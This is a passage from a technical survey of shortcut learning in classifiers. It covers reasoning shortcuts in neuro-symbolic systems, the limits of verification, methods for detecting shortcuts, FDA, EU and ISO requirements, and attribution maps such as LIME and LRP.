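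Some philosophers would object to settling the matter by convention or convenience. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) criticises the view that what a mental state means depends partly on the purposes of whoever describes it. Neander argues that, when challenged, this view tends to turn into one of its rivals, such as the view that mental content doesn't exist or that natural facts determine it. The argument concerns minds, so it doesn't threaten the conventional meaning of a printed word, but it does count against saying that the internal state means *snow* merely because an engineer finds that description useful.

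Others doubt that natural facts determine a single precise content. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that no existing theory based on information or function can pick out contents as precise as those we usually attribute to mental representations. How much this matters for a classifier depends on which contents remain possible. If its state is indeterminate between *snow* and *pale area*, the classifier was still correct about the husky on snow, but if the state is indeterminate between *snow* and *wolf*, there is no fact about whether it made a mistake. Someone who thinks the state has no content can still say that the printed word was false and that the state tracks snow, meaning only that snow changes the state and the state changes the output. An experimenter can check this without a theory of content.

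## When logical rules and verifiers use the learned label

Engineers write rules that rely on a label, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian", whatever the label means. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns an image into symbols that can be true or false, and fixed logical rules derive an answer from them. Some of these systems guarantee that every answer follows the rules. But the guarantee only covers the step from the symbols to the answer, and the network still has to learn which pixels should make a symbol true.

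Developers often have labels for the answers but not for the symbols, which cost more to annotate. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, therefore trains the network through the rules. The network gives a probability to each combination of symbol values, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to it. Training makes the correct answers more probable, but the sum doesn't depend on which combination is the true one.

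### Right answers from swapped symbols

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the car may go otherwise, and the training data give only the correct answer, "stop" or "go". The table shows a network that has swapped the two symbols.

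| What is in the scene | Symbols that are true | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | "red light" | stop | stop |
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | stop | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop |

The car always gives the correct answer, so its accuracy can't reveal the swap. Another network might make "red light" true for a red light or a pedestrian and never make "pedestrian" true. It would also always answer correctly. Its "red light" symbol would fit a disjunctive reading much better than the husky classifier's label did. Marconato and colleagues call both solutions reasoning shortcuts.

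Now suppose an ambulance uses the same network with one more rule. In an emergency, it may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians.

| Scene in an emergency | Symbols that are true | Answer from the rules | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | "red light" | **go** | stop |
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | **stop** | go |
| Both | both | stop | stop |

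The ambulance drives towards a pedestrian and waits at a red light when nobody is crossing. The new rule is correct and the software applies it correctly, but the swap now affects the answer.

In the snow example, a correlation in the data made the label's meaning uncertain, and photographs of wolves on grass would have helped settle it. Here the meaning is uncertain even if the training data includes every combination of pedestrians and red lights, because the "or" in the rule produces the same result for three different scenes.

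Gaps in the data can also cause reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2026 introduction to the subject by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, describes a network that reads handwritten digits but learns only from their sums. If its only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

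### Counting the unintended solutions

Let g be the true combination of symbol values in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network outputs, and β the rule that turns a combination into an answer. The network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data.

The intended solution is α(g) = g, and any other map that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. A network that has learned a shortcut has already reached the best possible value of the training objective, so training it longer or on more examples of the same combinations will not remove the shortcut.

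Marconato and colleagues prove that the number of these maps equals the number of deterministic solutions, meaning those that always output the same symbols for the same combination of true values. The proof assumes that an invertible function produces each image from the true symbol values and a style, such as someone's handwriting, and that this function varies smoothly with the style. The image therefore determines the true values. The proof also assumes that those values determine exactly one answer.

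The maps that fit the data are easy to count by hand if the training data have no errors and include every combination, and if the network can learn any map. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) show in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that each answer then multiplies the count by m^m, where m is the number of combinations that lead to it. In the driving example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps fit the data. One is the intended solution and the other 26 are shortcuts. If we add a symbol for a green light and allow the car to go only on green, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of maps rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

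The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* addresses the simpler question of whether exactly one map satisfies the constraints. The 2026 paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. For example, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the driving rule unchanged.

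A network can also divide its probability among several maps. Marconato and colleagues show that removing all the deterministic shortcuts also removes these mixtures if the system meets a condition called extremality. Under this condition, when probability is divided between any two combinations that lead to different answers, the most probable answer must be less probable than the top answer under the more decisive combination alone. DeepProbLog meets this condition, but some systems that use fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true, may not.

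### Why accurate answers don't limit the symbol errors

For many tasks, a very low error rate on answers such as "stop" and "go" does not limit how wrong the symbols can be. The 2026 introduction includes an impossibility theorem to this effect, which another group proved in 2024.

The theorem compares the usual training loss for the answers (the answer loss) with the same loss for the true combination of symbols (the symbol loss). It also uses knowledge complexity, the number of combinations the correct answer rules out, averaged over the answers in the data. If knowledge complexity is less than the total number of combinations minus one, a network can have zero answer loss and an arbitrarily large symbol loss.

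The driving example has four combinations. "Go" rules out three of them and "stop" rules out one. If half the scenes require stopping, the knowledge complexity is 2, which is less than 4 − 1 = 3, so the theorem applies.

The theorem assumes that the true symbols contain everything in the image that matters for the answer, that the rules give the right answer whenever the symbols are definite, and that the network can learn any function. It proves that a bad network exists, but not that training will find it.

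Training often finds a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system until they had 30 nearly optimal networks of each kind for each of two tasks. The tasks were to decide whether three bits contained an odd number of ones and to add two handwritten digits, and the training sets included every combination of bits or digits. All the networks learned shortcuts on the first task. On the second, 82.9%, 96.7% or 100% did, depending on the system.

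The share fell to zero in both tasks when the researchers made each symbol depend only on its own part of the input, a restriction called disentanglement. The same restriction would leave only the intended solution in the driving example, because "pedestrian" could no longer depend on red lights. But a street scene doesn't come divided into separate inputs, so someone has to mark where the pedestrians and lights are or use an object detector, which can have shortcuts of its own.

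### What the remedies cost

The counting formulas also show what other remedies would do in the driving example. The next table assumes that the training data include all four combinations. The row for the emergency rule also assumes that the system has accurate information about whether there is an emergency and that its symbols don't otherwise depend on this.

| Added to the training | Maps that still fit |
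|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Reconstruction of the scene from the symbols | 6 |
| Symbol labels for one of the three "stop" combinations | 9 |
| Symbol labels for two of them | 3 |
| Symbol labels for all three | 1 |
| Correct answers under the emergency rule | 4 |

Reconstruction means training a second network to recreate the image from the symbols. This prevents the first network from giving two different scenes the same symbols, but it doesn't rule out the swap, which still gives each of the four scenes different symbols.

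The emergency rule removes the swap because, in an emergency, a pedestrian alone requires "stop" and a red light alone requires "go". Four maps remain, the correct one and three shortcuts. "Pedestrian" is correct in all four, and they differ only in whether "red light" is correct when there is also a pedestrian. The three shortcuts are harmless for these two rules because that difference never affects the answer under either one.

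Experiments confirm that a well-chosen second task can prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on a few pairs of digits, using the sums, the products or both. They measured how accurately the systems recognized the symbols by F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects, and has a maximum of 100. All three systems scored 0.0 with sums alone, 37.6 to 78.1 with products alone, and 98.3 to 99.8 with both. Some second tasks don't rule out every shortcut. In the 2026 introduction's example with two sums, also asking which digit is larger rules out one shortcut but leaves another.

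A harder test used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. With these pairs, a network can read even digits as odd ones and odd digits as even ones and still get every sum right. Every network processed the two digits separately, but this disentanglement was not enough to prevent shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), a fuzzy-logic system. The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all its symbols about equally often.

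| Added to the training | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: symbols | LTN: answers | LTN: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Symbol labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Symbol labels alone barely helped these two systems, but they worked well with the entropy penalty. For the third system, which also learns to predict the answer directly, the best combination was symbol labels with reconstruction, which scored only 61.5 on the symbols.

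The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. Its F1 score was 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the symbols. Adding symbol labels raised the symbol score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the remaining error came from the labels, because annotators had missed many of the features that would permit a left turn. A developer who adds symbol labels may therefore see the system's measured performance fall even though its symbols have become more reliable.

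Some methods need fewer labels. One assigns each new image to a symbol by its similarity to a few labelled examples, called prototypes. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a single example per symbol provably reduces shortcuts if the symbols are reasonably easy to separate, but existing versions need a new hand-designed loss for each task. Marconato and colleagues report that prototypes did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead tie each network output to exactly one logical symbol. This significantly reduced shortcuts compared with earlier methods, but they tested it on variants of the handwritten-digit tasks, which are much simpler than street scenes.

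All of these remedies assume that people wrote the rules. If the system also has to learn the rules, wrong symbols and wrong rules can compensate for each other. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues counted the shortcuts in the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. There were 64 shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when the system also learned the rule. They found that the usual remedies often failed in this setting.

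### Networks that are uncertain about their symbols

When the available data can't determine what a symbol should mean, a network could at least assign it low confidence, but ordinary training doesn't produce this. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* that existing systems were highly confident in symbols that were often wrong.

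Many systems calculate the probability of each symbol independently, which helps explain the overconfidence. Suppose a network is given an image of a pedestrian and assigns "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. The probability that neither is true is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75 and training penalises the network. The network can give "stop" a probability of 1 only by giving at least one symbol a probability of 1, whether or not that symbol is the right one.

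The BEARS method trains several networks, rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones about the symbols, and averages their outputs. If one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "pedestrian" and another labels both "red light", both networks and their average give "stop" a probability of 1. But the average gives each symbol a probability of only 0.5, a sign that users shouldn't rely on either symbol.

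The researchers measured overconfidence by calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error from 0.84 to 0.58 for all the symbols together, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the symbols relevant to stopping or driving forward. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, but 5 to 10 were enough in these experiments.

The uncertainty also shows which symbol labels would be most useful to collect. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with BEARS chose 50 objects for people to label and exceeded 90% accuracy on the symbols. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when the objects were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty.

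Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute that independent probabilities are the problem. They trained networks to check that at most one of two traffic lights was on, using handwritten ones for "on" and zeros for "off". The networks with independent probabilities did not arbitrarily settle on one of the permitted combinations. They attribute earlier reports of this behaviour to a training loss that used only examples obeying the rule.

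However, each network in that experiment was shown only one of the two lights, so the counting condition leaves a single solution. Both symbols must be true when both lights are on, because that is the only forbidden case, and each must be false when its own light is off. The task had no ambiguity that could make the networks uncertain, so the result doesn't carry over to a network that is shown a whole street and trained only on "stop" or "go".

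The paper also proves that this kind of training is a special case of disjunctive supervision, in which an example's label is a list of acceptable classes. In the driving example, the label "stop" amounts to "pedestrian only, red light only or both". This disjunction is part of the supervision, whereas the one in the disjunction problem is a possible meaning of a symbol.

### What a proof about "pedestrian" establishes

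Suppose an engineer proves that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true. The proof is valid even if the network has swapped the symbols, but, as the emergency table shows, the ambulance will then drive towards a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light. The proof is only about the symbol, so the engineer needs separate evidence that the symbol is true when there is a pedestrian.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, extend such proofs to the networks themselves. Their example is a car that must slow down at a stop sign. A stop sign is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, so they train a second network, called a specification network, to detect stop signs. If f is the network that drives the car and g is the specification network, the property to prove for every image x is:

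if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier translates both networks and the property into a logical formula and searches for an image that violates the property. If the search proves that no such image exists, the property holds for all possible images, including untested ones. If it finds one, engineers can inspect the failure. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on an existing verifier, Marabou, and applied it to networks trained on German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

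This is a much stronger result than a test on a finite set of images, but it still depends on g. Suppose engineers prove the same property for pedestrians, and g detects 990 of the 1,000 pedestrians the car meets. The proof guarantees that f outputs "decelerate" for those 990. For the other 10, the "if" part is false, so the property holds whatever the car does. To conclude that the car slows down for every pedestrian, the engineers would also need to know that g outputs "yes" whenever a pedestrian is present. The verifier can't prove this, because its only definition of a pedestrian is g.

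Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data than f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This helps if the two datasets have different accidental features. But if both datasets show people mostly on marked crossings, as in the earlier braking example, f may slow down at the same crossings that g detects. The property would then be easy to prove, although both networks would miss people elsewhere.

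The verifier may also find violations in images that no camera would produce. Xie and colleagues suggest limiting the proof to realistic images, which another specification network could recognise. The proof would then depend on which images that network classifies as realistic, and it could leave out an unusual but real scene, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks as a common standard. Every manufacturer would then have to prove its claims about the same "pedestrian" symbol. Engineers could also examine that one network far more thoroughly than each company could examine its own. But any shortcut the engineers missed would weaken the proofs for every car certified with that network.

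## Finding shortcuts by testing data and outputs before release

Ordinary testing doesn't show that a symbol such as "pedestrian" tracks pedestrians, because a classifier scores highest by using whichever cue best predicts the label. On new photographs like the 200 in the earlier example, a snow detector would be about 95% accurate, and a classifier that uses only the animal's shape about 90%. A developer who releases the more accurate classifier would therefore release the snow detector. A larger test set from the same source would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

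Better tests exist, but most of them require someone to suspect a particular cue first.

### Checking the data before training

A developer can run the easiest check before the classifier is finished. The developer removes the target from the training images, trains a small classifier on what remains and compares its accuracy with guessing. What remains could be the background, a narrow strip around the border, or a record of which hospital or camera produced the image. In the wolf example, snow alone would predict the label correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same check would have exposed the problem in the pneumonia data, where the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

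The developer has to remove the target without leaving its shape behind. Blacking out each animal along its outline leaves a hole shaped like a wolf or a husky, so covering it with a rectangle is safer. The check also misses any cue that is removed along with the target, such as ink on a mole.

A positive result shows that a classifier could use the cue, not that it does. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this difference on text classifiers. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The researchers had a language model propose patterns like this one and kept those that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Of ten such patterns, the network BERT relied on nine and a similar network, RoBERTa, relied on six. When the task was to judge whether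 reviews were positive or negative, the researchers found patterns that correlated with the labels but none that the networks relied on.

### Testing on conflict images

Once a developer suspects a cue, the most direct test is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of target and cue. In the wolf example, this reverses the ranking, because the snow detector gets every conflict image wrong while the shape reader is still about 90% accurate on them.

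The difficulty is finding enough conflict images. If a classifier's true error rate on them were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n images would be 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a developer needs at least 59 conflict images without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If the classifier makes one error, the developer needs at least 93.

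If 5% of images are conflict images, collecting 59 of them takes about 1,200 random images on average, or about 1,450 to be 95% sure of getting enough. In the wolf example, half of the conflict images are huskies on snow and half are wolves without snow. A classifier can fail on one kind and not the other, so the developer should test each kind separately, which doubles the number of images.

| Error rate to rule out | Conflict images needed, with no errors | Random images needed if 5% are conflict images | Random images needed to test two equally common kinds |
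|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 1,160 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 2,360 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 11,960 |

Searching for conflict images takes less effort than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. But the images a search finds may be easier or stranger than those the classifier will process in use.

Published results can make this kind of testing look easier than it is. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that the correlation between bird and background doesn't hold in the official Waterbirds validation set. Researchers who use that set to choose between models have far more conflict images than most developers would. Delzer and Bender make a similar criticism of earlier studies and argue that those studies overestimate how well the remedies would work in practice.

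Poor accuracy on a group also isn't proof of a shortcut, since some groups, such as subtle hip fractures, are simply harder to classify.

### Changing only the cue or only the target

A developer can avoid this problem by comparing the classifier's outputs for a picture and an edited copy of it. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a wolf on snow "wolf". The developer could make one copy that replaces the snow with grass and another that replaces the wolf with a husky.

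Testing either edit alone leaves two possible explanations. If the classifier labels the husky on snow "wolf", it could be responding to snow alone or to either cue. Testing the wolf on grass distinguishes the proxy from the disjunction, because only a classifier that responds to either cue would label both images "wolf".

Developers should record scores as well as labels. The two-weight classifier's labels depend only on snow, but its score also falls when the wolf's shape is removed, so changing the cut-off later could make the labels depend on shape too.

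An edit can also change more than the developer intended. To guard against this, Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model remove a pattern from a text with as few changes as possible. A program then confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model confirmed that the correct label had not changed. They counted a network as relying on the pattern only if removing it reliably lowered the network's probability for the associated label.

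Images are harder to check because no simple program can confirm that an edit removed the snow and left the wolf unchanged. It helps to include control edits, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between radiographs.

Editing also makes it easy to produce 59 conflict images of each kind. But the sample-size calculation then applies only to edited images, and a classifier may make more or fewer errors on real ones.

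### Testing at new sites

External validation requires outside data labelled to the same standard as the training data. It is good at exposing cues peculiar to one source, such as a hospital's metal token, even if nobody knows about them in advance.

Testing at a new site can miss a shortcut if the cue is also linked to the target there. If the background matches the animal in a share m of the new site's photographs, the snow detector's accuracy is m. The shape reader's accuracy is 90% everywhere, so the snow detector scores higher wherever m is above 0.9. It could do so at all three test sites if they were all in snowy country. Some of the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues studied could likewise still predict the target at another hospital.

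A fall in accuracy at a new site is also ambiguous, because an unfamiliar scanner can cause it even when the classifier uses no shortcut. External validation is therefore more informative if the developer reports accuracy on conflict images at each site. The developer should also calculate AUC within each hospital, because combining data from different hospitals can inflate it, as happened with the pneumonia model.

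### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Some cues are partly legitimate. Older patients are more likely to have certain diseases, for example, so some use of age in a model may be appropriate. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore count a model's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They measure unfairness mainly by how much the model's error rates vary with age.

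They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on the NIH radiographs. Each network had a second output that estimated the patient's age from the same internal features. Strengthening the training signal from this output made the features carry more information about age, and reversing the signal made them carry less.

The researchers measured how much age information a network's features contained by freezing them and training a linear predictor of age on them. For ordinarily trained networks, the predictor was off by 11.9 years on average. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to estimate age, and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age.

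The researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 signal strengths, and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly were less fair. They repeated the test on a biased version of the data, made by removing many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and on a balanced version, in which they matched the ages of patients with and without effusion. They ran a separate test on a classifier for skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means networks with more age information were less fair.

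| Condition and data | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age information and unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | yes |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | yes |
| Effusion, balanced | close to zero | −0.12 | no |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | no |

The networks trained on biased data were much less fair than those trained on the original data, but their AUC was slightly higher (0.901 against 0.882). A developer who looked only at AUC would have preferred the less fair networks.

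The results also show that checking the data isn't enough. Acne had the largest age gap but no detectable shortcut, while the original effusion data had a small gap and a weak shortcut. The acne classifier was still much less sensitive in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that differences like this can have causes other than shortcuts, such as a condition looking different in different groups.

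The acne result, however, is only weak evidence that the classifier had no shortcut. Its correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.07) is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

Knowing how much age information a network contains is also not enough to tell whether it uses age as a shortcut. Among networks from which a linear predictor could estimate age to within about nine years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training, but by 47% after biased training. In another experiment, on detecting enlarged hearts, unfairness rose as the networks encoded race more strongly. Some of those networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so the test can also produce a better model to release.

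Shortcut testing needs a record of the attribute for each patient and enough computing power to train many networks. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is, and small subgroups can make the results misleading. It also tests a training procedure, using a family of similar networks, rather than the single network a company plans to sell.

Several detectors need less computation and examine only the features of one trained network. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them. On artificial features with no shortcut, three detectors reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors in this test to agree eliminated the false alarms, and the group still detected shortcuts of moderate strength. Only five detectors responded to a weak shortcut, presumably including the three that always respond.

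On one collection of real chest radiographs, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged a shortcut linked to the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count was three to five out of ten. Even if those ten agreed, that would be limited evidence of a shortcut, because many of these detectors test whether the network's features contain information about an attribute. Brown and colleagues showed that a network can have that information without using it as a shortcut.

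### Finding failing groups automatically

All the methods so far, except external validation, require someone to suspect a particular cue first. Slice discovery instead searches for groups of images on which a classifier does unusually badly. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two main approaches. One clusters the failures by similarity, then has a person or a captioning program describe each cluster. The other uses a multimodal model to tag every image with attributes such as "outdoors", then searches for tags that correlate with errors.

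In a 2026 comparison, Konforti and colleagues tested whether such methods could rediscover landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. They used an ordinary network and a concept bottleneck network, which first predicts named features, such as the bird's size, and then uses those predictions to choose the class. Their own method, which works only on the second kind, looks for errors that share a pattern of mistaken or unusual features.

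For each known failing group, the researchers took the best-matching group that a method had found. The table shows what share of the matched group's ten most typical images, and of all its images, belonged to the known group.

| Method | Ordinary network: top ten | Ordinary network: whole group | Concept network: top ten | Concept network: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 5% | 62% | 24% |
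| GEORGE | 34% | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| *HiBug2* | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Konforti and colleagues | – | – | 83% | 76% |

Domino was the best of the older methods at finding typical examples, but only 5% of the images in its whole group were correct on the ordinary network. A developer might recognise the problem from the first ten images, but would be using mostly wrong images if they retrained on the whole group.

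The new method found a second cue in Waterbirds. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are waterbirds, and the network misclassified some landbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. It classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. The method's main drawback is that someone has to label the features, and Waterbirds has 112 for parts of the bird alone. A developer also has to train a concept network, which may not have the same shortcuts as the network meant for release.

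Descriptions in words make a failing group easier to understand, but they can be wrong. In a task that classified celebrities as male or female, one program described a group of misclassified women as "native", and Domino described them as "man". A developer who believed either description might collect the wrong extra data.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to interpret the evidence as well as to describe it. For each class, it calculates how the average features of correctly classified images differ from those of misclassified ones. It then searches image captions or radiology reports for the sentences that best match this difference. GPT-4o reads these sentences and suggests attributes that the misclassified images might lack. LADDER tests each suggestion by checking whether the error rate is at least 10% higher on images without the attribute.

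For pneumothorax, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the cue a radiologist had earlier found by reviewing a similar model's errors. The sentences retrieved for waterbirds mentioned the ocean, and those for landbirds mentioned bamboo forests. On medical images, Ghosh and colleagues report a 50% improvement over Domino and another earlier method in identifying typical members of the failing groups. Konforti and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

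Captions and reports contain only what someone thought worth writing down, and radiologists rarely mention a scanner's settings. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also gave the language model information from the image files. They found that errors were linked to a setting that determines whether high pixel values appear light or dark. Zech and colleagues had found similarly reversed images by hand. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) presents a method that also combines images with reports and other records, and can audit a medical classifier without access to its internal workings.

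A failing group shows which images a classifier gets wrong, but not necessarily why. Achara, Manickam and colleagues note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) that the errors could come from one cue, several cues or a lack of evidence for the target. A developer can use the group to guess the cause, then test that guess with edited images.

These methods also depend on the classifier making errors on the data they search. The snow detector makes ten errors on the 200 images, which may be too few to form a clear group. It would make no errors on a validation set chosen like the training photographs in the original husky experiment, so slice discovery would miss the shortcut.

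### What regulators and standards ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about shortcuts in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance for companies that want to sell medical devices with AI. The FDA says a model can learn features peculiar to a scanner or clinic, or rely on a ruler that appears in pictures of melanomas, and that such correlations are hard to notice if the test data contain them too.

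The draft recommends that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests using at least three US sites in different regions. It also calls for separate results by patient group, site, equipment and other relevant confounding factors. A company that suspected its classifier of relying on surgical ink could treat ink as one such factor and report results for images with and without it. But the sections on data and validation don't call for tests on images that show the suspected cue without the disease, or the disease without the cue.

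The draft also doesn't require each subgroup to be large enough for a statistically reliable result, unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. It asks only for a reasonable number of patients. A classifier that made no errors on ten conflict images could still have a true error rate as high as 26% on such images, at the 95% confidence level.

The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The related *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) is final and covers planned changes to a device. Retraining on new data can introduce a new shortcut, so a company that updates its classifier would have to repeat the tests.

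The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the setting where people will use the system. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Conflict images could help developers meet these duties, but neither article specifically requires them. Representative data may contain very few conflict images, since they are rare wherever the correlation is strong.

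These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties mostly don't apply to cars, because cars have their own approval rules.

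For road vehicles, the most relevant documents are international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Developers who follow it identify "triggering conditions", features of a scene that can lead the system to behave dangerously, and test how the vehicle responds to them. If engineers suspect that a classifier relies on marked crossings, a pedestrian away from a crossing is a triggering condition, so this standard comes closest to including a conflict test. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Its published scope includes the quality and completeness of data, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument, but doesn't mention tests that separate a target from a correlated cue.

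## Finding shortcuts by examining what the model uses

Developers can test a suspected cue with edited images, and slice discovery can suggest one if the classifier makes errors. They can also examine how the classifier arrives at its outputs, including the correct ones.

### How attribution maps work

LIME, the method behind the attribution maps of huskies and wolves in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the classifier's outputs. It has five steps:

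1. Divide the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, hiding a random selection of regions in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts these probabilities by adding up one number for each visible region, using only a few regions (ten in the paper's main image example).

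The map then highlights the regions with the largest positive numbers.

Suppose the two-weight wolf classifier from the earlier example receives a picture with two regions, a wolf and the snow around it, and that hiding a region sets that region's feature to zero.

| Visible regions | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 99.4% |
| Snow only | 95% |
| Animal only | 90% |
| Neither | 50% |

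If the four copies have equal weight, the best formula assigns 0.27 to the snow and 0.22 to the animal, so the map would highlight both about equally. But this classifier's label follows the snow on every conflict image. The map correctly shows that both regions raised the probability for this picture, but it doesn't show which one determines the label when they conflict.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used a method that requires access to the network's internal workings. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for a class and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Unit i therefore receives

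R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j,

where R_j is the share of unit j in the next layer and z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score. In the wolf example, the score of 5.14 divides into 2.94 for snow and 2.20 for shape.

Other common methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

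### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that uses statistics to summarise the small patterns in a picture. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and had excellent test accuracy, including on horses.

For a picture of a horse, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

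The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but left the network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

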